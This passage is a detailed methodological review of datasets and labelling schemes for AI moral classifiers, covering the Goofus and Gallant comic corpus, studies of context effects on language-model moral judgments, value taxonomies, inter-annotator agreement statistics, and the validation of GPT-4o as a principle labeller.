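| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go north | 0.274 | 0.310 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

Only five of the 36 actions leaned towards "unacceptable": beating an informant and going north, south, east and west. Going south had the worst balance of all, and annoying one's teammates scored almost as well as helping them. A designer who used these scores unadjusted would discourage walking more than shooting. Some of these results may be due to the workers' phrasing, which also affects how an agent behaves.

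Peng and colleagues count neutral sentences as normative, which is reasonable if the aim is only to avoid bad behaviour. They suggest a classifier with three labels (normative, non-normative and neutral) for anyone who wants a model that produces only good behaviour.

Adding a third label, "neutral", would not help with mixed actions, such as the boy's confession that he broke his father's camera, because it would be as misleading as either of the other labels. The usual softmax output cannot distinguish a neutral action from a mixed one. With two labels, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits, so equal logits give 0.5 whether the sentence contains nothing of moral interest or both something good and something bad. A better design would make two separate yes-or-no predictions, one for whether the sentence describes anything people would approve of and one for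 whether it describes anything they would object to. Going south would get "no" for both, and the camera confession "yes" for both. To train such a classifier on the comic, someone would have to label the good and bad parts of each panel.

The binary label also doesn't show how serious an offence is. Clausen and colleagues exclude etiquette from their survey of moral datasets because being impolite is not the same as being morally wrong. The comic's labels don't distinguish the two, which could be a problem for an agent. If every route to its goal involves at least a small offence, the labels give it no reason to prefer interrupting someone to hurting them.

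Finally, the transfer scores exclude the sentences that divided the judges, roughly two-fifths of each collection, but a classifier in use would have to label such sentences too. If the test sets are representative of the remaining sentences, the zero-shot classifiers would match a clear human consensus on about 46 per cent of the original *Plotto* sentences (0.741 × 555/900) and 41 per cent of the science fiction ones. The judges reached no clear consensus on most of the others.

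### What happened before, and to whom

People may have disagreed about these sentences partly because they saw too little of the story. The science fiction summaries average 89 sentences each, and the classifier reads one sentence at a time. Peng and colleagues give the example "Lyta accuses Sinclair of attempting to murder the ambassador". The accusation may be brave or malicious, depending on what Lyta knows. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may label a sentence acceptable because it looks harmless alone, even if it describes bad behaviour in context. The classifier may also label a sentence unacceptable when it describes a hero using violence to protect someone.

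Now that language models can read a whole scenario, the problem is how they respond to its context. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested this response in 22 models available in November 2025, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset, in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "Do not kill". In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

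They then had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each dilemma, and reviewed these by hand:

- The consequentialist variation spells out the benefits of breaking the rule. Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes.
- The emotional variation describes the suffering vividly. The hostages scream and plead in a recording.
- The relational variation makes the victims people close to the person deciding. The hostages are "your family".

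This gave 302 basic dilemmas with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question or reorders the options, so the researchers asked each question in three forms and two orders, ten times each. The share of these 60 answers that favoured breaking the rule served as the model's probability of doing so. The effect of the context is then a simple difference:

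shift = p(break the rule, with added context) − p(break the rule, basic dilemma)

In the basic dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Added context moved nearly all of them towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Initially stricter models shifted about as much as the others. Letting models reason step by step before answering made little difference in the two cases Sauter and Schirmer tried, except that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, became less responsive to consequences.

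In the same study, 132 people responded to 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of any dilemma. Their answers shifted in the same direction as the models', but for different reasons.

| Average shift, in percentage points | Consequences | Emotion | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (20 dilemmas) | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.1 (all dilemmas) | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (all dilemmas) | 17.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

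People responded most strongly when the victims were close to them and least strongly to an explicit list of benefits, but most of the models responded most strongly to the benefits. This difference may partly reflect the instructions, which told people to follow their first intuition. The participants were also mostly young Europeans, so other groups might respond differently.

Models that agreed with people on the basic dilemmas did not necessarily respond to context as people do. Sauter and Schirmer sorted each answer into "break the rule", "keep it" or "ambiguous", and GPT-4o mini matched the human answers most often, on 65 per cent of the dilemmas. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, matched only 35 per cent, yet for two of the three kinds of context its answers shifted more like people's than GPT-4o mini's did. Its shifts correlated with the human ones at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61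 for emotion, where 1 would mean that the context moved the model most in exactly the dilemmas where it moved people most. For GPT-5.1 all three correlations were below 0.11. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and most of the models' correlations were lower. The study therefore gives good evidence that models respond to context, but much weaker evidence about which models respond as people do.

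The study also lacks an important control. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test additions with no moral relevance, such as a remark about the weather, so some of the shift could come from lengthening or rewording the dilemma. This is a greater concern for the consequentialist and emotional variations, which add ten words or more on average, than for the relational ones, which mostly replace a few words.

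The researchers could make one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, respond more or less strongly to context. They recorded the model's internal activations for a dilemma with and without the added context, averaged the differences over many dilemmas, and added or subtracted a multiple of that average while the model was answering. This lowered scores on general benchmarks by one to three points. They suggest that a legal system might need to ignore such context while a personal assistant might need to respond to it, so somebody has to decide how strongly a model should respond in each use.

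The comic classifier does not allow for that decision. In the hostage dilemma, the action is "I kill the leader" in all four versions, so a classifier that reads only this sentence must give the same verdict each time. Giving it the full scenario would help only if the labels also reflected the context, and a majority verdict often would not. Across the 20 dilemmas, an average of 57 per cent of people were willing to break the rule in the basic version and 69 per cent when the victim was someone close. In a dilemma with those shares, the majority would favour breaking the rule in both versions, so the label would stay the same despite the 12-point difference.

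## Drawing up the list of principles

A verdict label needs only two options, but there is no agreed number of reasons for calling an action right or wrong. Researchers who want annotators to name a principle must first decide whether to let them answer in their own words or have them choose from a fixed list. If they use a fixed list, they must also decide how many principles it contains, how general each one is, and whether annotators can assign several to one action.

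The size of the dataset limits these choices. The comic has about 800 panels with principle labels, so a list of 54 principles would have an average of 15 panels per principle, while a list of eight would have about 100. A short list is therefore easier to learn, but its labels give less information about each action. Al Nahian and colleagues have drawn up lists for the comic twice, using quite different methods.

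### From free text to eight classes

In 2022, Al Nahian and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe the "social principle" in each panel in their own words. The workers also received a sheet of 38 examples the researchers had thought up. Some were broad, such as "Respect", and others were rules for one situation, such as "Don't eat food off the ground". Workers didn't have to use the sheet, but the researchers call it the most "leading" part of the instructions, so some of the vocabulary in the answers probably came from it.

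The team received 900 annotations and removed those that conflicted with the comic's own verdict, which left 772 panels. This probably removed some of the panels with the least obvious lessons. The researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories, compared the results, and repeated this until they agreed on 16 classes. The classes replaced the workers' wording in the dataset. Each panel was given only one class, so if an answer mentioned two principles, one of them was dropped.

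Next, the team dropped the three least common classes, which they do not name, leaving 13. The smallest class they kept, "sensibleness", has only 13 panels, so the dropped classes were presumably no larger. The example sheet includes "Don't Lie", "Nonviolent" and "Don't bully", but none of the 13 remaining class names refers to lying or violence. Panels about lying may have been in a dropped class, or the researchers may have put them in a class such as "respect". Either way, a developer could not use these labels to check whether a classifier handles honesty badly.

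Finally, the researchers merged the 13 classes into eight. They explain only two of the mergers, but the number of panels in each class shows what happened to the remaining classes.

| Class in the list of eight | Classes it came from | Panels |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | Attentiveness (75), patience (38), caution (37), sensibleness (13) | 163 |
| Friendliness | Unchanged | 130 |
| Humility | Politeness (61), humility (46) | 107 |
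| Cooperation | Cooperation (65), assistiveness (42) | 107 |
| Respect | Unchanged | 106 |
| Cleanliness | Unchanged | 85 |
| Law-abiding | Unchanged | 38 |
| Self-care | Unchanged | 36 |

The smallest class thus became the largest, and 92 per cent of the panels now labelled "sensibleness" had a different label before. The authors changed "patience" to "sensibleness" because they decided that patience is a form of good sense. That is reasonable, but they didn't ask any annotators about it. A boy who can't wait his turn now violates the same principle as a boy who doesn't look where he is going, though anyone trying to correct an agent would want to know which of the two it resembled.

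The researchers say they mostly merged small classes with similar meanings. But they also merged attentiveness, the fourth largest of the 13 classes, and kept law-abiding and self-care separate even though each had fewer than 40 panels. It is also unclear why they merged politeness with humility rather than respect. The mergers changed the principle assigned to about a third of the panels (253 of 772).

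### From 54 values to 27

For the 2025 corpus, Al Nahian and colleagues rejected free text because the answers would be too diverse for a classifier to generalise from. They started from the 54 values in a taxonomy by Kiesel and colleagues, which is based mainly on a survey by Schwartz, with values added from three other widely used lists. The taxonomy groups the values into 20 categories and those into four broader ones. For example, "be polite" and "be honoring elders" form the category "conformity: interpersonal".

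To shorten the list, Al Nahian and colleagues ran Kiesel and colleagues' value classifier on the text of the comic, without further training, and obtained 27 matching values, which they do not list in the paper. These do not seem to be simply the taxonomy's 27 ways of behaving ("be ..."), as opposed to its 27 end states ("have ..."). *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)* (2024), a set of slides on the project, shows part of the labelling prompt, whose list includes the end state "have a comfortable life".

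This method keeps the values the classifier can recognise, which may not be the ones the comic teaches. Kiesel and colleagues trained their classifier on arguments about public questions, such as whether a country should adopt austerity. Even on similar arguments, its recall averaged only 0.19, so for a typical value it missed about four-fifths of the cases.

A value can stay on the list even if the classifier's recall is low, because it may need only a few correct predictions. Suppose one is enough, the value occurs in ten panels, and the classifier has a 19 per cent chance of recognising it each time. The chance that it recognises the value at least once is 1 − 0.81^10, or 88 per cent. The values most likely to be dropped are those the classifier almost never recognises.

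"Be neat and tidy" is a likely example of a value missing from the list because the classifier failed to detect it. It occurs in about ten of the 5,020 American arguments (0.2 per cent). It occurs in none of the arguments used for testing, so Kiesel and colleagues could not measure how well the classifier recognises it. Yet cleanliness accounts for 85 of the 772 panels labelled in 2022. Some values may also be on the list only because of false positives, since the classifier's precision averaged 0.40.

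A better version of the classifier could have reduced both problems. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) enlarged the collection from 5,270 to 9,324 arguments, partly because they considered the original too small for training. A BERT classifier did improve, but the new arguments are again mostly about public affairs, so they contain little about chores such as tidying a bedroom.

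Asking people would have been more reliable and wouldn't have taken long. Kiesel and colleagues' annotators took an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds to check an argument against all 54 values. At that speed, three people could each have checked 200 panels in about nine hours, and the researchers could have kept every value that came up more than a few times. Alternatively, they could have used the 20 existing categories, which would have shortened the list without removing any part of the taxonomy, but "be honest" would have been merged with being helpful, forgiving and loving under "benevolence: caring".

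The 2025 method does have one safeguard. Al Nahian and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to label the panels, and allowed it to suggest a new principle if none on the list fitted. Frequent suggestions would have been a sign that the filter had removed too much, but the researchers do not report how often it made them. GPT-4o also had to name at least two principles for each panel, ranked by how well they represented the action, whereas the 2022 labels allowed only one.

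### Rules, foundations and violations

Other datasets use specific norms instead of a short list of virtues. For *Moral Stories*, Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) gave crowd workers a norm and asked them to write a story with one action that follows the norm and another that breaks it. In a story for the norm "It's expected to keep your pets on a leash", James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on her leash for an hour or lets her run free. Both actions achieve his aim, so the only intended difference is whether he respects the norm.

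This order avoids the problem of choosing a label, because the norm comes first and the worker writes an action to fit it. Norms this specific also help a classifier tell the two kinds of action apart. Its accuracy rose from 84 to 92 per cent when it received the norm as well as the action. But each of the 12,000 stories has a different norm, so a principle classifier would have no fixed set of classes to choose from. To test their models on unfamiliar norms, Emelin and colleagues used software to group the norms into 1,000 clusters of similar sentences. Similar software could help to turn free text into a list, although it might well put all the rules about dogs together, whether they concern safety or kindness.

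The norms in Moral Stories come from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a larger collection of 292,000 "rules of thumb". Crowd workers wrote these rules about 104,000 one-line situations, as if explaining good behaviour to a five-year-old. Each rule had to be neither too vague nor too specific. For the situation "Not tipping my cashier last Tuesday", the instructions describe "It's rude to be cheap" as too vague and a rule that mentions last Tuesday as too specific, and recommend "It's usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores". Forbes and colleagues concede that this requirement is subjective and may be the hardest to check. Even with this guidance, 260,000 of the 292,000 rules are unique, which supports Al Nahian and colleagues' decision to give up free text.

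One situation can have several rules, and they can conflict. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a narrator who asks a boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex. The dataset keeps both the rule that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable and the rule that it's not right to tell people who to spend time with.

Annotators also tagged the rules with moral foundations so that the rules could be compared. The foundations come from a theory in social psychology, according to which people's moral intuitions rest on a few basic concerns. Forbes and colleagues used five pairs: care/harm, fairness/cheating, loyalty/betrayal, authority/subversion and sanctity/degradation. Annotators could choose any number of them, including none. In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to chatbot replies and added a sixth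 pair, liberty/oppression. They wrote their own definitions because they found no single definition of any foundation in the theory's main texts.

Those definitions affect which judgments fall under each principle. Some psychologists have proposed honesty as a separate foundation, but Ziems and colleagues left it out because they had not found it in an early look at their data. They put lying under betrayal instead, and a question in the workers' qualifying test gives "Lying is wrong" as an example of loyalty/betrayal. *Social Chemistry 101* defines loyalty as obligations to one's "group, family, and nation", which would not obviously cover lying to a stranger.

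Another option is to list violations instead of virtues. In MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text-based games, annotators used written definitions to mark actions for deception, stealing and other harms.

In an invented example, a boy tells his mother that he has finished his homework, though he has not started it. The table gives the labels this action would probably receive under each system.

| System | Probable label |
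|---|---|
| 2022 lists of 13 and 8 | "Respect", as neither has a class for honesty |
| Kiesel taxonomy, 54 values | "Be honest" and "be responsible" |
| Kiesel taxonomy, 20 categories | "Benevolence: caring" and "benevolence: dependability" |
| *Moral Stories* | A norm such as "You shouldn't lie to your parents about homework" |
| *Social Chemistry 101* | A rule such as "It's wrong to lie to your parents", tagged authority/subversion |
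| *Moral Integrity Corpus* | The same rule, tagged loyalty/betrayal |
| List of violations | Deception |

Everyone would agree that the boy lied, yet only some of these labels would let a developer search the data for lies.

### Does a principle count the same way every time?

All the fixed lists assume that a principle can recur in many actions and have the same moral significance in each. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true.

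In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross proposed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, show gratitude, be just, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming others. The duty to keep promises also covers honesty, because Ross thought that anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises not to lie. These are "prima facie" duties, which means each always counts for or against an action but can be outweighed. If you have promised to meet a friend and come across an accident on the way, you may have to break the promise to help the victims. Ross offered no formula for weighing the duties and did not claim the list was complete.

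Ross's view is compatible with a fixed list if annotators can attach several principles to an action and mark each separately as upheld or violated. Stopping at the accident upholds the duty to help and violates the duty to keep promises. The 2025 corpus cannot record this, because a panel's two principles share one compliance flag. Its ranking does not help either, since the principle that best represents an action is not necessarily the one that matters most. *Value Kaleidoscope*, by Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, uses the term "value pluralism" for the view that several correct values can be in tension.

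Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, rejects even the claim that a duty always counts in the same direction. Normally, if I borrowed a book from you, I have a reason to return it to you. But Dancy argues that if I discover you stole it from the library, I have no reason at all to return it to you, rather than a reason that something else outweighs. A feature can even count for one action and against another. Giving someone pleasure usually makes an action better, but a bully's enjoyment makes the bullying worse.

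If Dancy is right, "cooperation" can correctly label a panel in which Gallant helps to tidy a classroom and still be a poor guide to other situations, because helping a friend to cheat is also cooperation. The list would be useful for describing and searching past cases, but it would be risky to reward an agent whenever its action matched an approved label.

Generalists, who think that morality rests on principles, have several replies. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that a principle can include its own conditions, such as "return what you borrow, unless the lender had no right to it". Others say that some words already contain a moral judgement. "Be compliant" is an unreliable principle because an order can be wrong to obey, but it is much harder to think of a case in which being just counts against an action. A list-maker who accepts the first reply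 will write longer and narrower entries, more like those in *Moral Stories*, and will need more data. One who accepts the second will prefer "be just" to "be compliant" and "cooperation".

People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) argue that this would be inexplicable if right actions had no pattern in common. A particularist can answer that people may recognise a pattern that nobody could write down as principles. Verdict classifiers also generalise from examples, but their success doesn't settle the matter, because what they learn is spread over millions of weights and nothing guarantees that eight or 27 named principles would capture it.

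The comic cannot settle it either, because the labeling scheme builds in an answer. The compliance flag always marks Goofus's action as a violation. If Goofus joins his friends in teasing someone, an annotator cannot record that he was wrong to cooperate, and must instead find another principle that he broke. The data therefore cannot include a case in which upholding a principle makes an action worse.

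### Testing a list before using it

Whichever side is right, researchers can find many of a list's faults with a small trial before they pay for thousands of labels.

The trial should first check the list's coverage, so annotators need a "none of these" option and a space to write what is missing. Kiesel and colleagues invited such comments and received 48 additional descriptions, including "be fair" and "be modern", but judged that existing values or combinations of them covered most of these. A small trial can miss gaps. If annotators never choose "none of these" in 100 randomly chosen panels, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent. The trial should also include text from the setting where the agent will work, because a list that covers a children's comic may have no entry for killing.

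Overlap is easiest to measure if people can choose several principles for each action. Suppose that 40 actions receive "assistiveness" and 100 receive "cooperation", with 36 receiving both (the numbers are invented):

P(cooperation | assistiveness) = 36/40 = 0.90

P(assistiveness | cooperation) = 36/100 = 0.36

Nearly every case of assistiveness is also one of cooperation, but not the reverse, so assistiveness is best treated as a kind of cooperation. If the reverse were also true, the two entries would be near-synonyms and merging them would lose little. Overlap between cases is better evidence for a merger than the researchers' sense of which words are similar. In 2022, for example, Al Nahian and colleagues found that their classifier had trouble telling cooperation from humility, a pair they had kept apart. Storing the narrowest labels and computing the broader ones from them lets a later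 user undo a merger.

Researchers should test definitions on borderline cases, written before they see how annotators respond. The slides on the *Goofus and Gallant* project define "be curious" partly as "wanting to learn new things" and "be capable" partly as "trying new things even if they're hard", so a boy who takes up the violin fits both. Descriptions can also be circular. According to *Consolidating Strategies for Countering Hate Speech Using Persuasive Dialogues* (2024), Kiesel and colleagues' 54 values come with 218 short descriptions, and one of those for "be creative" is "being more creative".

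A definition can also settle a case in a way few people would expect. Ziems and colleagues' definition of betrayal makes clear which category lying belongs to, and workers had to answer at least six of seven test questions correctly before they could start. Passing shows that a worker has learned the researchers' system. To find out whether it matches how people ordinarily classify actions, researchers would have to give the same questions to people who have not read the definitions.

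## Collecting principle labels and measuring agreement

The comic already shows whether the behaviour in each panel is right or wrong, but someone has to decide which principle the panel teaches. Al Nahian and colleagues had crowd workers label the principles in 2022 and again for the 2025 corpus. They then had a language model do the labelling, and people checked a sample of its answers.

### One answer per panel

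For the 2022 dataset, Al Nahian and colleagues divided the work into four tasks. Nobody worked on more than one.

1. A worker judges whether the action in the panel is socially acceptable, which tests whether the comic's own verdict is clear.
2. Another worker describes the picture in short sentences that mention only what is visible. "The boy seems frustrated" is not allowed, because it guesses at his state of mind.
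3. A reviewer removes mistakes from the description and adds anything missing.
4. A final worker sees the picture, the description and the caption, and writes down which social principle the action upholds or violates.

The captions leave out the boys' names so that the final worker cannot assume Goofus is misbehaving. This is sensible, but the worker still sees the drawing, and anyone who grew up with the strip would probably recognise him. The ban on guessing at thoughts also means that a description may not show whether an act was deliberate. Knocking over a friend's tower of blocks, for example, is careless if it was an accident and unkind if it was deliberate.

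The team reports no measure of agreement on the principles, and could hardly have calculated one. Each of the 772 panels it kept had at least one of the 900 annotations, so at most 128 panels had more than one, and at least 644 had only one. When a panel has a single answer, nobody can tell an eccentric reading from one that everyone would share. Sorting the answers into classes afterwards makes the wording consistent but does not reveal which readings are eccentric.

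The procedure is also an expensive way to collect principle labels. If every annotation went through all four stages, the team paid for about 3,600 tasks, and only a quarter of them produced a principle label. The descriptions were useful for training text models, but the same budget could have paid for three people to name the principle in each panel.

### Three people with three choices each

The 2025 crowd task collected 1,200 responses, three for each of 400 panels. Al Nahian and colleagues recruited 150 workers from English-speaking countries and gave each of them eight panels. For each panel, workers chose the three most representative principles from the list of 27. The team used the most frequently chosen principle as the panel's label.

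If all three workers choose "be responsible" and "be honest" for a panel, and each adds a different third principle, the first two tie with three votes each. The team does not report how it broke such ties. The final dataset also would not show that the losing principle had equal support, or that the winner in some other panel had only two votes.

To measure how far the workers agreed, the team used Fleiss' kappa, which came to 0.54. Kappa compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement expected by chance, P_e:

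κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is for two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is for any fixed number. In this invented example, three annotators each choose one principle per panel for four panels.

| Panel | Honest | Polite | Responsible | Pairs of annotators who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
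| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 of 12 |

The observed agreement is 7/12, or 0.583. The chance agreement depends on how common each answer is overall:

P_e = (4/12)² + (3/12)² + (5/12)² = 0.347

κ = (0.583 − 0.347) / (1 − 0.347) = 0.36

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when there are few options. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide for software researchers, gives an example in which two people agree on 10 of 15 yes-or-no decisions. They would have agreed on about half by chance, so kappa is only 0.32. With 27 principles used about equally often, chance agreement is about 4 per cent, so kappa is almost the same as the raw agreement. If each worker had chosen one principle, a kappa of 0.54 would mean that two workers chose the same one more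 than half the time.

But each worker chose three principles, and Fleiss' kappa allows only one choice per person, as Moons and Vandervieren (2023) point out in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*. Al Nahian and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this, and the method greatly affects the result. The next table shows the kappa that three methods would give if workers used all 27 principles equally often and any two workers always shared one, two or all three choices.

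| Method | 1 in common | 2 in common | 3 in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the nine choices as coming from nine people | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Divide the principles both chose by those either chose | 0.14 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Treat each principle as a separate yes-or-no question | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The method in the top row never gives a kappa above 0.25, because one person's three choices always differ from each other, so the team cannot have used it. The middle row uses proportional overlap, and the bottom row is the basis of Moons and Vandervieren's extension of Fleiss' kappa. If the team treated each principle as a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.54 would mean that two workers typically shared about 1.8 of their three choices. The team may instead have used only one choice from each worker. The figure is hard to compare with any other until someone recalculates it from the original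 responses by a stated method.

### Is that level of agreement low?

Al Nahian and colleagues describe the agreement score of 0.54 as moderate. They found that workers often chose different principles for the same panel, and worried that the labels would be too sparse for a classifier to learn from. Similar studies suggest that the workers did no worse than people usually do on this kind of task.

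Machidon and colleagues had three people judge each scenario. Fleiss' kappa for their verdicts was 0.755, but the overlap in their choices of principle was 0.42 for everyday actions and only 0.265 for scenarios where someone makes an excuse for not doing a duty. The overlaps are not corrected for chance, so corrected figures would be even lower.

Agreement is also low when people look for moral content in pictures. *MoralCLIP* (Condez, Tavares and Magalhães, 2025) trained a model to group images and captions by moral meaning. A classifier had labelled much of the training data with five moral foundations, so the researchers had twelve university students check 200 of the images, with three students assigned to each. For every foundation, the students marked the image as showing a virtue, a vice or neither. The researchers told them to answer quickly and go by their first impression, and later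 excluded one student whose answers hardly varied.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, but it also handles missing answers and corrects for small samples. For the four panels in the example above, alpha is 0.41 where kappa was 0.36. With hundreds of items, the two are almost identical.

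| Foundation | Agreement among students (alpha) | Classifier against the students' majority (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.417 | 0.451 |
| Purity | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| In-group loyalty | 0.293 | 0.338 |
| Authority | 0.217 | 0.024 |
| Fairness | 0.184 | 0.233 |

Because the students answered a separate question about each foundation, these figures avoid the problem of multiple choices. The low value for fairness needs careful interpretation, however, because the students reached a consensus on fairness for 94.6 per cent of the images, more than for any other foundation. Most of the images are probably unrelated to fairness, so most answers were "neither". When one answer is that common, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements are enough to lower alpha or kappa. Moons and Vandervieren discuss this as the prevalence paradox.

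Condez and colleagues conclude that the students' check validates their classifier, but it does not do so for authority, where the kappa of 0.024 is practically chance. The classifier had been 84.7 per cent accurate on authority for images from the collection it was trained on, but the labels there average many people's ratings, and the team had removed ambiguous images. Only the students' check revealed how badly the authority labels carried over to new images.

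Training the annotators is the usual remedy for low agreement. *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) collects German passages in which a speaker appeals to moral values to support a demand. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently decided whether each passage made such an appeal, with a kappa of 0.71, and an expert settled their disagreements. Six annotators then practised on 200 passages while the team improved the manual, and afterwards labelled the moral values in the rest.

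The 0.71 agreement figure applies only to the yes-or-no question. For the values, one person labelled each passage and another reviewed the labels, because the team found that having two people label every passage independently took too much time. The corpus therefore has no agreement figure for its value labels, which are the labels most like the comic's principles.

Two annotators can have a high kappa and still make the same errors. Three experts later rechecked the test-set passages labelled not moralizing and relabelled 278 of them as moralizing. The final test set has about 708 moralizing passages, so the first round had missed roughly two-fifths of them. On a smaller set of 150 passages, experts agreed with each other more than student assistants did, and found more moralizing passages (38 per cent on average, against 23 to 24 per cent). The experts included the project's leader, so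 their agreement partly reflects how well they had learned the project's definition.

### Labelling by language model

Al Nahian and colleagues labelled principles with GPT-4o instead of training people to do it. They gave the model only text, although GPT-4o can also read images, so one worker described each picture and another checked the description. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the description, the caption, the compliance flag and the list of principles with definitions, and asked for two ranked principles with an explanation of each.

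They repeated the request five times per panel and kept the most frequent answer in first place, breaking ties at random. For second place they again took the most frequent answer, or the next most frequent if that principle had already come first. The 819 panels required 4,095 requests.

The researchers treat a repeated answer as a sign that the model is confident. Repetition reduces random variation, but five answers from one model are not independent. If GPT-4o tends to confuse politeness with respect, it will probably do so all five times, and the vote will hide the mistake. Using several models would help only a little if they share the same tendencies. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models had an average overlap of 0.687 with one another when choosing principles for everyday scenarios, about twice the overlap between models and people.

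This method also saves little human work. Describing the pictures took two people per panel, and checking a sample of the labels added about 300 reviews. That comes to about 2.4 pieces of human work per panel, compared with three in the crowd task, and writing a description probably takes longer than choosing from a list. A model that took the pictures as input would remove most of this work.

### Approving a label is easier than producing it

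Human reviewers saw the same information as GPT-4o and the two principles it had chosen. They could accept one or both, or select "None". In a first trial of 50 panels, with two reviewers per panel, reviewers accepted at least one principle 91 per cent of the time. This must be a share of the 100 individual reviews, since 91 per cent of 50 is not a whole number. The team then labelled the remaining panels and checked a random 100 of them. Reviewers accepted at least one principle in 93 per cent of cases and both in 61 per cent.

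Reviewers rejected both principles in 7 per cent of cases and one of the two in 32 per cent. The paper does not report how often the single rejected principle was the one ranked first. People reviewed 150 of the 819 panels, and the other 669 went into the dataset without human review of their labels.

Getting a label approved is easier than matching one that a person has produced independently, mainly because several principles can fit the same action. Suppose that a reviewer would accept any of six principles for a certain panel. Even two principles drawn at random from the list of 27 would then include an acceptable one 40 per cent of the time:

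1 − (21/27 × 20/26) = 0.40

If a model picked two of the six acceptable principles at random for each panel, reviewers would approve both every time, but its first pick would match the reviewer's first choice in only one panel out of six. The high approval rate therefore shows that GPT-4o rarely chooses an absurd principle, but not that it chooses the principle people would choose.

Seeing a suggestion also changes people's answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community discussions. In the main experiment, groups of five labelled 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, with or without suggestions from GPT-4.

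| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority of workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's average F1, scored against the workers' majority | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The workers could still choose any label, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. They felt more confident with suggestions but did not work faster. All five were also much more likely to agree, so a high kappa among people who have seen the same suggestions is poor evidence that the labels are reliable.

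The workers' own labels show that they would often have answered differently if left alone. They were labelling themes rather than moral principles, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but nothing suggests that moral principles are easier to judge independently. The reviewers of the comic had even less freedom, since they could not propose a principle of their own.

### A stronger test

A better check would have people produce their own labels before they see the model's. It could work like this:

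1. Choose at least 100 panels at random, and add a separate group of difficult ones to look for particular weaknesses.
2. Have three or more people label each panel independently. Give them the same information and definitions as the model, and ask for a first choice, a second choice or "none of these".
3. Compare the model's first choice with theirs, and the two pairs of principles by their overlap. Report the results for each principle as well as the average.
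4. Ask new reviewers to approve or reject pairs of principles without knowing where they came from. Some pairs should come from the model, some from people and some from a random draw.

The last step would provide a baseline for judging an approval rate of 93 per cent, which would mean very little if reviewers also approved 90 per cent of the random pairs.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), a study of moral judgements in English and Chinese, compares moral foundation scores from five language models with human ratings. Two of the study's researchers rated 40 mostly difficult cases without seeing the models' scores, and the models' median score broadly followed their ratings. Outsiders would have been better raters, since co-authors already know how the scale is meant to work.

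People will disagree with each other in such a test, so the model should not have to match them perfectly. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing whether the model does as well as another person would. Each annotator is left out in turn, and the test compares how well that annotator and the model agree with the rest. Suppose that Ann and Ben choose "be responsible" for a panel, Cara chooses "be polite" and the model chooses "be responsible". When Cara is left out, the model wins because it matches both Ann and Ben, while Cara matches neither. When Ann is left out, she and the model each match Ben but not Cara, so they tie.

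Over 50 to 100 panels, this comparison gives the share on which the model does at least as well as each person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. The test gives the model a small advantage because it is cheaper. The model passes if, with that advantage, it does significantly better than at least half of the annotators. The test is easy to pass when the annotators hardly agree, so the result needs to be reported with their level of agreement.

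This version needs people who each label many panels, but the workers in the 2025 crowd task labelled only eight. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets where different people label different items. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and tests whether agreement in the mixed group is at least about as good as agreement in the all-human group. About 100 items are often enough.

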